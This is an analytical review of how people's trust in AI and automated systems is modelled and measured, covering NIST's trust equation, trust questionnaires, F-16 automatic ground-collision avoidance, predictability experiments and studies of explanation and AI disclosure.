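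| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Printed weight | Correct weight | Measured value | Sufficiency | Weight × sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 85% | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Security | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 99% | 0.099 | 0.005 |
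| Explainability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 75% | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| Safety | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 85% | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.03 | 0.031 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to a perceived technical trustworthiness of 0.074. The printed weights give 0.073, so the errors barely change the total.

The second user is a college student whose AI system picks music for him. He rates the risk at 2. His ratings add up to 44, and the draft's weights for him are correct.

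| Characteristic | Student's rating | Weight | Measured value | Sufficiency | Weight × sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.205 | 90% | 0.450 | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.205 | 95% | 0.475 | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.205 | 85% | 0.425 | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.068 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Security | 3 | 0.068 | 30% | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| Explainability | 2 | 0.045 | 2% | 0.010 | 0.000 |
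| Safety | 2 | 0.045 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 2 | 0.045 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Privacy | 5 | 0.114 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Stanton and Jensen compare the two users only on accuracy. Summed over all nine characteristics, the student's total is 0.288, almost four times the doctor's, even though the medical system is at least as good as the music system on every characteristic. It makes sense that the doctor's total is lower, because a system that is wrong one time in ten can kill patients if it makes diagnoses but is only a nuisance if it picks songs.

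The doctor and the student both rate accuracy at 9, yet it has a weight of 0.138 for her and 0.205 for him. She cares about more things than he does, and the weights must add up to 1, so each thing counts for less.

The examples do not give a final figure for trust. Stanton and Jensen describe the doctor as a risk-averse 56-year-old woman with low technical competence and a lot of experience with AI, but they have no method for turning that description into a number for UTP. They give no figure for user experience either.

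### Problems with the equation

Because PTT is a sum, a good score on one characteristic can make up for a bad score on another. The doctor gives safety and explainability the same weight, so if the system's safety fell from 85% to 60% while its explainability rose from 75% to 100%, her total would stay at 0.074. Few doctors would accept a much less safe system because it was more explainable. Similarly, the doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, yet the system's score of 0% only removes one of the nine terms from the sum.

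Muir had already seen this problem with simple addition and proposed extra terms that multiply the expectations together. Multiplying all nine characteristics would be too strict, since a score of 0% for accountability would reduce the doctor's trust to zero however safe and accurate the system was. A better rule might set a minimum for each characteristic that the user considers essential and add up the scores only if the system meets every minimum.

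The treatment of risk causes a bigger problem. Within one context the risk is the same for all nine characteristics, so it can come outside the sum:

PTT = (weighted average of the measured values) / *r*₍a₎

With a risk of 10, a system that scored 100% on everything would have a T of only 0.1. If T is a likelihood, even the most trusting doctor would have at most a one in ten chance of trusting that system. A music system that scored 50% on everything would have a T of 0.25.

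The formula also sets no scale for risk. In the examples, sufficiency stays between 0 and 1 because the users rate risk from 1 to 10 and the measured values are at most 100%. If a user rated risk from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5, an accuracy of 90% would give a sufficiency of 1.8. The total could then exceed 1, and T would no longer be a likelihood. Stanton and Jensen list how to scale sufficiency and how to rate risk among their open research questions.

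Some evidence suggests that people do not discount for risk as heavily as this. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people in the United States to read about one of three AI applications that had worked either well or badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust after good performance was 5.03 for an assistant that recommends phone plans and 4.66 for a medical diagnosis app. If people divided by risk, the gap should be far larger, unless they considered a wrong phone plan almost as serious as a wrong diagnosis. The comparison is rough, because the descriptions differed in more than their risk and the readers had nothing at stake.

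Mayer's model keeps risk separate from trust. A person takes a risk if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, so a doctor can think highly of the software and still decide that the stakes are too high to use it. Stanton and Jensen summarise this view but then include risk in perceived trustworthiness, which makes a good system seem less trustworthy whenever the stakes are high.

### Whether the factors are independent

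Stanton and Jensen treat the factors they multiply as independent probabilities, which they say is only for illustration. In a footnote, they acknowledge that people with more trust potential may also perceive systems as more trustworthy. If so, the equation counts the same disposition twice.

McGrath and colleagues also measured how much their participants trusted machines in general. This tendency correlated with trust in the application they had read about when it had performed well (between 0.41 and 0.67 for the three applications), but not when it had performed badly (between −0.09 and 0.15). Multiplying UTP by PST would produce this kind of pattern, since raising UTP from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.32 to trust if PST is 0.8, but only 0.08 if PST is 0.2. The result supports multiplying the two factors but does not show that they are independent, because a trusting person may also have formed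 a better opinion of the system. The study gives less support to including age, gender and education in trust potential, as Stanton and Jensen do, because these attributes together did not significantly predict whether people intended to use any of the three applications.

The definitions of user experience and technical trustworthiness overlap. Stanton and Jensen say that counting errors or assessing the quality of the output can measure effectiveness, which is part of usability. A system that often gives the wrong diagnosis would then score lower on both user experience and accuracy.

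### What the equation leaves out

Stanton and Jensen argue that perception determines trust, but *m*₍c₎ is a measured value, which they expected to come from standards NIST was developing. The user's judgement affects the result through her weights, her estimate of the risk and her experience of using the system. Suppose one doctor knows that the software is 90% accurate and another wrongly believes that it is 60% accurate. If they agree about everything else, the equation gives them the same level of trust. It therefore cannot represent the most obvious way for trust to go wrong, a mistaken belief about how well the system works.

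The Future of Life Institute (2021), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pointed out in its comments on the draft that the medical example leaves out the patient. The doctor is the user, but the patient bears most of the risk of a wrong diagnosis and may not trust the doctor. The omission is serious because the equation has only one term for risk and does not specify whose risk it is.

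The institute also noted that the draft did not define the nine characteristics, and proposed adding loyalty to them. A diagnostic system could serve the patient's health, the hospital's wish to cut costs or the doctor's wish to avoid liability, and users will trust it less if they think it serves someone else's interests. Loyalty is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. But as a tenth term in the sum, it would have the same weakness as the other nine, because high accuracy could offset disloyalty.

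### A rival account: how the doctor reads the cues

To represent a mistaken doctor, a model must include how she forms her opinion of the system. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process with their trustworthiness assessment model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*. They start from the user's own standards, which they liken to a list of requirements. She can tick a requirement, cross it out, or leave it blank if she does not know whether the system meets it. Her assessment is accurate if her marks match what the system actually does.

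In one of their examples, a novice might accept a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy because it does better than he would alone, while an expert might demand 95%. Software that is 90% accurate would then be good enough for the novice but not for the expert. In the NIST equation, both would give its accuracy a sufficiency of 0.09 if they rated the risk at 10. A system can also perform differently for people who have the same standard. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90% accuracy in detecting skin cancer, a system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets only the first patient's requirement.

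The user fills in her list from cues. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* gives several for a physician deciding whether an AI system has correctly identified a broken bone. The physician can look at the image himself, read the system's explanation, compare similar fractures or check other professionals' annotations.

To apply the four conditions on cues to the doctor in the NIST example, suppose that her software is 90% accurate overall but only 75% accurate (an invented figure) for patients over 80, who fill most of her beds. The figure for older patients is much more relevant to her ward than the overall figure, but it is not available to her if the manufacturer has not published it. If the manufacturer has put it in an appendix to the manual, she may not detect it during a busy shift.

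Even if she sees the 75% figure, she may not use it well. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people's perceptions depended more on a small sample of their own experiences than on large-scale tests. Early errors also seem to have more influence than later ones. She may discount the figure if the software got her first two patients right, or distrust the software even for younger patients if it got them wrong.

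A reasonable judgement can still be wrong. If the manufacturer never released the figure for older patients, the doctor may have interpreted every cue correctly and still trust the software too much. Publishing the figure would help, but giving her more training would not.

Many of her cues come from other people, whose standards may differ from hers. The hospital's managers may have approved the software because it saves money, and she may take their approval as a sign that it is accurate. Such a cue can also be deliberately false, as in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), Liao and Sundar warn about prominent cues that influence people's trust without reflecting a system's ability, intentions or process. But they do not dismiss every cue from outside the system. A hospital's approval is useful evidence if the hospital tested the software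 on patients like hers.

### What the rival model gains and loses

The assessment model addresses the main faults of the equation. The user's propensity to trust sets a threshold, and she is willing to trust the system if she perceives its trustworthiness to be above that threshold. The stakes set a separate threshold for acting on that trust. A dangerous ward therefore makes the doctor more reluctant to rely on the software, but it doesn't make the software seem less trustworthy. Schlicker and colleagues also reject simple addition. They expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can greatly change the result.

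In return, the model makes no numerical predictions, because how people combine cues is left to future research. This also makes the model hard to refute. If a user trusts a poor system, a researcher can always find some cue that the user missed or misread. For a fair test, researchers have to name the cues and predict their effects in advance.

Hannig, Trappen and colleagues came close to this in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025). They studied a German university that offered its members a chatbot built on a bought-in language model and displayed with the university's logo and colours. ChatGPT always warns users on screen that it can make mistakes, but the university's chatbot showed a warning only on the login page. The researchers predicted that users would trust the university's chatbot more and notice fewer hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

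Both predictions were right among 116 people who regularly used both systems, and these users also perceived the university's chatbot as more private. They were partly right about privacy, because the university kept chats out of the training data. The study surveyed existing users, so it cannot show that the logo or the missing warning caused the differences. If they did, this would be another problem for the NIST equation, because the appearance of the screen would have changed how accurate users thought the chatbot was, and the equation treats appearance and accuracy as separate factors.

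### Measuring trust with questionnaires

Testing either model requires measuring what people perceive. The most widely used questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five of its statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers reverse the 1-to-7 ratings for the distrust statements, then average all twelve.

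McGrath and colleagues found that this scale works well in several respects. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, and the gaps were similar for the car and the phone-plan assistant. A statistical model of people's intention to use each application explained 35–64% of the variation without the trust scores and 73–88% with them. Some of this increase probably comes from the wording, because a person who has just agreed that she can trust a system is likely to agree a minute later that she would follow its recommendation.

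Gutzwiller and colleagues examined the scale in 2019 for positive bias, a tendency to produce scores that are too high, and Schlicker and colleagues cite their work as evidence that it can produce biased results. Such a bias is compatible with the favourable findings. If the scale added half a point to everyone's score, the medical app would still score two points higher after good performance than after bad, so a researcher could safely compare the two groups. The bias would matter to anyone trying to establish overtrust, which depends on the level of trust itself, so a score of 4.66 does not show whether people trust the app too much.

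It is also unclear what the total represents. Schlicker and colleagues point out that the scale mixes statements about trustworthiness ("The system has integrity"), trust ("I can trust the system") and familiarity ("I am familiar with the system"). Someone can know a system well and still distrust it, or trust a system they have never used.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but McGrath and colleagues found that the answers formed two groups, roughly the negative and the positive statements. Averaging the answers can hide this. A person who gives 7 to all twelve statements, and so strongly trusts and strongly distrusts the system, scores 4.5, close to the 4 scored by someone who gives 4 to everything. A doctor who relies on her software but checks every diagnosis might resemble the first person more than the second. Stanton and Jensen cite research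 suggesting that the healthiest working relationships often combine high trust with high distrust, but their equation has only one number for both.

Körber's 2019 questionnaire, the 19-item TiA scale, avoids some of this confusion because it has separate subscales for familiarity, propensity to trust and trust itself. Researchers testing the NIST equation would need this kind of separation, because they cannot tell whether trust is the product of trust potential and perceived trustworthiness if one score combines all three.

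Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed the methods in use and criticised the field. Researchers often invent their own questions without validating them, and many measure one aspect of trust and call it trust as a whole, so two studies' results can differ simply because they measured different things. They also object to measuring trust only once, since it changes as people gain experience. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version of the Jian scale for repeated use during a task. In two further studies, its scores varied with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it, much as the full scale's did.

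NIST's own work on user trust has also moved to questionnaires. According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page (SI is "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI under an executive order of September 2026), its researchers tested existing scales on federal employees and members of the public, and published the results in 2025. The scores were mostly related to other variables as theories of trust predict.

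The participants in that study only imagined using AI systems, so they had nothing to lose. NIST has since used the findings to write questions for the field tests in ARIA, a programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts in which people try out working applications.

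## Predictability: fighter pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, an American fighter jet, takes the controls from the pilot and pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots risk their lives when they trust the system, because it can take over at hundreds of miles per hour. They can switch it off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on. Much of that trust depends on whether they can predict when the system will act and what it will do.

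### How Auto GCAS takes control

The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or distracted, or may have fainted because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

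Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity (8 G). His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. The jet then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor didn't know whether the student had woken up or the automatic collision-avoidance system had acted until they watched the recording after the flight.

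Such a system has two parts, which the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* calls the monitor and the controller. The monitor computes the aircraft's future path and compares it with the height of the ground in an onboard database. The controller is an autopilot that flies the escape manoeuvre.

In the F-16 this manoeuvre is always the same: the jet rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 G. Koltai, Ho and colleagues reported in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014) that the controller takes over when 1.5 seconds remain before the manoeuvre would be too late to clear the ground. Suppose a jet is diving towards a ridge and would just clear it by pulling up four seconds from now. The controller does nothing for another 2.5 seconds, which gives the pilot a chance to pull up herself.

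According to NASA, the system warns the pilot, locks the controls if she does not react, and returns full control once the aircraft has cleared the nearby terrain. But Lockheed Martin mentions an override and describes a student who regained consciousness during a recovery and pulled up harder, so the lock can't be absolute.

### Why leaving the pilot alone came before saving her

The engineers ranked their requirements, and avoiding the ground came last. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list them in order:

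1. Do no harm. The system must not endanger the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with the mission by acting when the pilot doesn't need it.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, explains that in practice this order means the software disables itself if it can't verify the sensor data on the aircraft's orientation, because a recovery based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The software also does nothing if it can't establish that a collision is imminent. A pilot could therefore die in a case where a system that intervened more readily would have saved them.

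The justification is that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering with them. Suppose one system could prevent 98 of every 100 crashes but interrupts so often that half of all pilots switch it off. A more cautious system could prevent only 90, but every pilot leaves it on. If both groups of pilots are equally likely to crash, the cautious system prevents 90 crashes and the eager one 49. (These numbers are invented.)

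Needless activations can also be dangerous, since an unexpected pull-up may distract or disorient the pilot. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cite a pilot who thought a single mistake by the automation would probably make pilots turn it off. They connect this with a common assumption that machines are perfect, which leads people to trust a machine too much at first and then lose that trust quickly when it errs.

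Older collision systems only gave warnings. They were prone to false alarms, and a warning is no use to an unconscious pilot. A system that flies the aircraft itself can protect an unconscious pilot, but its false alarms are more disruptive, so the engineers had to find out how late it could act and still prevent a collision.

To do this, they had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The 1.5-second margin, which Lyons and colleagues call the nuisance budget, came from these flights. It is the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when it would still work.

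Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor measure of urgency. A jet descending at 250 metres per second loses 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. If the engineers had added a fixed margin of 375 metres to the height needed for the pull-up, the system would have taken control from a pilot descending at 50 metres per second 7.5 seconds before it had to.

Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system activates no sooner than they would pull up themselves. A pilot who is awake and paying attention should therefore never feel it take over, and she can check this on every flight.

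### What pilots reported

Koltai and colleagues studied fifteen experimental test pilots, fourteen men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto GCAS and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. They completed an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions, attended conferences and joined the pilots for meals. Lyons and colleagues analysed interviews with fifteen test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base. The two papers share most of their authors and appear to describe the same pilots, so they are not independent evidence.

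Lyons and colleagues found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms influenced pilots' trust most. The pilots had also seen that the system was highly reliable in tests. They liked the escape manoeuvre because it matched their training, and they could anticipate it from two arrows on the head-up display that move towards each other as the danger grows.

Most of this concerns predictability. The pilots knew when the system would not intervene, when it was about to act and what it would do. But a system with few false alarms is also a higher-quality system, and no pilot flew a version that was equally reliable but harder to predict. The interviews therefore can't separate the effect of predictability from that of quality.

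Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind Auto GCAS, and pilots said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. Muir and Moray's plant operators likewise relied on faith before they had learned how predictable the pump was. An ordinary squadron pilot, who may never meet the engineers, lacks this reason for trust.

A safety system that pilots can predict may also tempt them to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects Auto GCAS to always save her may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows could help her do so by showing how close she is to the limit. Koltai and colleagues report that supporters presented Auto GCAS as an improvement to combat as well as safety, because some decision-makers believed good pilots don't crash. This promotion may have added to the temptation. Neither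 paper shows that pilots took more risks.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in operational squadrons for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). They asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, what stories they had heard and whether the system had changed their behaviour. They found that pilots generally received the system well, though some factors reduced their trust. The wider research programme of 2015–2018 included about 500 F-16 pilots, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies.

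Lyons says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially disliked a technology that takes full control of their aircraft. According to Service to America Medals, the first save, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds. A save is good evidence that the system works, but little evidence of whether it will interrupt a pilot who doesn't need it.

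### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest count from the Air Force. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its figure, so Lockheed Martin's may include one later save.

A count of saves does not measure how often the system failed or acted needlessly. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found a similar gap when he reviewed the programme in 2003, after the Air Force had halted it. According to Airman, the study he received had no denominators, so he collected flying hours to calculate the crash rate. The number of saves would also need to be divided by flying hours and reported alongside a record of needless pull-ups.

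Flight tests provide some of the missing evidence. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560 (3 divided by 1,670, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). The tests are also better evidence of whether the system works in danger than of how rarely it activates when there is no danger.

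### Separating predictability from reliability

To isolate predictability, researchers need machines that perform equally well but differ in how easy they are to anticipate. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues built such machines for a video game in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021). Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, had to protect cities from falling missiles. A software agent aimed at the missiles, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over aiming at any time.

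Four agents combined high or low reliability with high or low predictability. In simulations without a player, the reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the unreliable ones about 30%. The predictable agents tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right, while the unpredictable agents missed in random directions. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

Each player completed three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty with every agent. After each round, the player rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. The researchers measured reliance by how long the player controlled the crosshair personally, and measured mental workload with a standard questionnaire. The table shows the averages.

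| Agent | Trust | Missiles destroyed | Seconds of player control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and predictable | 7.82 | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Reliable but unpredictable | 6.28 | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Unreliable but predictable | 2.16 | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Unreliable and unpredictable | 2.17 | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| No agent | n/a | 64% | 25.1 | n/a |

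Among the reliable agents, predictability raised trust by about one and a half points, or 0.86 standard deviations (d), which researchers conventionally call large. If predictability had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur only about once in 900 experiments (p = 0.0011). Players also spent half as long correcting the predictable agent.

Predictability made no significant difference to trust in the unreliable agents. Both trust ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to differ. Players also controlled the crosshair for about as long as they did with no agent, which suggests that they had largely given up on the agents' help. They still reported a slightly lower workload with the predictable agent (p = 0.047, d = 0.26).

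The experiment does not fully separate predictability from performance. The reliable agents were about equally good on their own, but players destroyed more missiles with the predictable one. They may have trusted it more because they could anticipate it or because they got better results with it. To test this, researchers could stop players from correcting the aim, so that both agents produced the same results. The players also had nothing real to lose, as in the plant simulations.

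### Average performance and the next action

A player who knows that an agent hits 70% of its targets can predict its average performance. She can expect about seven hits in the next ten shots, but she doesn't know which shots will miss or by how much. To correct the agent's aim, she has to predict its next action.

A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose an agent misses by *b* + ε pixels along one direction, where *b* is a constant offset and ε is a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Its typical error, measured as the root mean square, is:

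√(*b*² + σ²)

In an invented example, the predictable agent has *b* = 40 and σ = 30, and the unpredictable one has *b* = 0 and σ = 50, so both have a typical error of 50 pixels. A player who learns the predictable agent's offset can aim 40 pixels the other way and reduce the typical error to 30. However long she plays, she can't correct for the unpredictable agent this way, because its offset is already zero.

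The kind of prediction that matters depends on the decision. An insurer setting a premium for a fleet of driverless taxis mainly needs the average crash rate. A cyclist beside one of the taxis needs to know whether it is about to turn. F-16 pilots need to know both how often Auto GCAS works, before they agree to fly with it, and what it will do in the next few seconds when they are close to the ground.

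### Learning systems and software updates

Auto GCAS is easy to anticipate because it has one manoeuvre and a fixed rule for starting it. A system that learns may have no rule that its users could state. The Centre for Military Ethics' *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons in which Heather Roff and David Danks argue that consistent behaviour is a good basis for trusting a simple tool. But they say a system that adapts to a changing environment requires what they call interpersonal trust, for which its operators would have to understand its underlying values, beliefs and dispositions.

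For a machine, this would mean understanding its goals and how it trades them off against each other, which could help an operator predict its behaviour in situations she has never seen. Roff and Danks recommend more training for operators, more transparent design and continual evaluation. They argue from what operators would need, and an experiment would have to show whether these measures improve people's predictions.

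A system that learns does not always change during use. If its developers stop training it before release, it may respond to the same input in the same way every time. A user can then learn some of the patterns in its responses, although its response to a slightly different input may still surprise her. If the system continues to learn after release, those patterns may disappear.

Many software agents built on language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds ten times in a row is only about 35% (0.9^10).

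A system that behaves consistently between updates can still surprise its users after an update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied people who decide whether to accept a machine's advice. With experience, they learn where the machine tends to be wrong and check those cases more carefully. An update can make the machine more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where they have learned to trust it.

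The researchers measured this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose a doctor uses diagnostic software on 1,000 patients. The old version is right about 800 of them, and she has learned which kinds of cases it gets wrong, so she accepts its answer for the 800 and correctly diagnoses the other 200 herself. After an update, she keeps the same habits. The invented figures below compare two updates that are equally accurate.

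| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the software gets right | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Of the original 800, still right | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| Compatibility | n/a | 1 | 0.875 |
| Patients the doctor and software get right together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The incompatible update raises the software's accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowers their joint accuracy from 100% to 90%. The software now makes 100 errors in cases that she no longer checks. It also gets 150 of the 200 difficult cases right, but she was already diagnosing those herself. She could restore their joint accuracy by learning the new pattern of errors, though some patients would receive a wrong diagnosis in the meantime.

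Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with people. An update that made the machine more accurate could make the person and machine perform worse together. They also found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. To make updates more compatible, they penalised new errors during training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

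Auto GCAS could face a similar problem. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system to increase its ability to activate. An upgrade that intervenes in more situations might prevent more crashes, but it might also intervene when pilots have learned not to expect it. Engineers could check for this by replaying recorded flights in which the old version correctly didn't intervene and counting how often the new version would.

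## Transparency: when explanations raise trust and when they lower it

The arrows that warn an F-16 pilot of an automatic pull-up are a simple kind of transparency, and she can check them against the ground in front of her. Most explanations of autonomous systems are harder to check. A student who reads that an algorithm adjusted her grade usually has to trust the explanation as well as the algorithm.

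In experiments, greater openness about a system has raised trust, lowered it or left it unchanged, depending partly on what it revealed and what people had expected. Designers often explain a system hoping to raise trust, but a good explanation of a bad system should lower it, so a rise in trust doesn't show that the explanation was good.

### Three explanations of the same grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes a dispute in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had graded different students, and the students with harsher graders complained. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades.

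Kizilcec tested this in a field experiment in an online course where learners graded each other's essays. An algorithm combined the grades for each essay and corrected for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Learners also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Of the 120 learners, 17 did not grade their own essay or submitted it too late, which left 103.

Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three messages:

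- Grade only (39 learners): a single sentence gave the grade and described it as the one she had received from her peers.
- Procedure (34 learners): the message explained that the algorithm had adjusted the grade for her peers' bias and accuracy, and named the statistical technique.
- Procedure and data (30 learners): she also saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had arrived at the final one.

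On the same page, she answered four questions about how well she understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much she trusted her peers to grade fairly. Her trust score was the average of her answers, from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted her as disappointed if the grade she had given herself was more than two points above the one she received.

| Message | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
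|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and data | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others did if they saw only the grade or if they saw all the data. There was no such gap among learners who saw only the procedure. Greater disappointment also correlated with lower trust in the grade-only group (−0.59) and the group with the data (−0.55), but not in the procedure group.

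Averaged over all learners, the message made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42). A researcher who had ignored expectations would have concluded that transparency had no effect. Kizilcec suggests this may be why earlier experiments had mixed results.

Learners who got the grade they expected and the least accurate message had the highest score in the table. The algorithm had adjusted their grades too, but the message called the result the grade from their peers.

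### Why the fullest explanation did not earn the most trust

Kizilcec's main explanation comes from research on procedural justice, which holds that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. The procedure message presented the adjustment as a correction for biased graders. The data may then have drawn learners' attention back to the result. For example, a learner who expected 17 points and received 13 might see that her peers gave her 16, 15, 13 and 12. She could then complain specifically that one of them thought her essay was worth 16 and that the algorithm took a point off the average of 14.

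The data may also have confused people. Learners who saw it as well as the procedure rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the procedure. Kizilcec adds that some learners may have blamed a lack of understanding to protect their self-image after a poor grade.

These ratings also complicate the result, because one of the four questions in the trust score was about understanding. A message that makes people feel they understand the system raises their score even if they don't think the grading is any fairer. Kizilcec combined the four answers because they were highly correlated, but the score still mixes trust with perceived transparency.

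The experiment also does not show which message led to the best-calibrated trust, because Kizilcec did not check whether each grade was right. Similar adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate in earlier work he cites. If a learner's grade was accurate and the data made her doubt it, the extra transparency led to undertrust. If the algorithm had wrongly lowered her grade, the data gave her a good reason to object, and the procedure message alone might have falsely reassured her.

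### An early result and later evidence

The result is early and comes from a small sample. The published statistics imply that about half the learners in the grade-only group, and about half in the group with the data, were disappointed. If the same was true of the procedure group, each cell of the table represents roughly 15 to 20 people. By a rough calculation, if the procedure message had no effect on disappointed learners, a difference as large as that between 3.02 and 3.72 would occur in about one in 13 experiments. A drop as large as that from 3.72 to 2.77 would occur by chance in about one in 30.

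Kizilcec describes the findings as initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation, with trust highest at a moderate level of transparency. Three messages are too few to establish a curve, and they also differed in the kind of information they gave. One explained a procedure, and another added individual grades. Learners might have responded quite differently to a longer account of the procedure without the grades.

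Later work does not support a general rule that explanations build trust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 concerned transparency or explainability, compared with 23 on accountability. Many assumed that explaining a system would build trust, but the evidence was unclear about when it does and which explanations help which people. The review did not calculate an average effect, so it neither confirms nor refutes Kizilcec's curve. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, also link the effect of transparency on people's use of an algorithm's advice to the algorithm's complexity.

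People also differ in how much they want to know. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people working in defence and security. One described trusting a system because the chain of command told him to, while another wanted to check its limits and understand where it had failed. People in junior positions tended to trust as instructed, while pilots and others with more control over their work tended to want to check. An explanation could therefore matter much more to pilots than to people following orders.

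Duenser and Douglas also report an argument that transparency is better at managing a lack of trust than at creating trust. Someone who can see what a system is doing faces less uncertainty, so she has less need to trust it. On this view, an operator who watches every step on a screen may rely on the system without trusting it much.

### Admitting that you used AI

People can also be transparent about whether they used an AI system. A professor who tells her students that she graded their essays with AI reveals something about how she works, but not how the software grades or why it gave an essay a B.

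In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied how disclosing AI use affects trust. Trust in the person or firm disclosing it fell in every experiment, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned of AI grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

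The researchers also tried softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Trust still fell, even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

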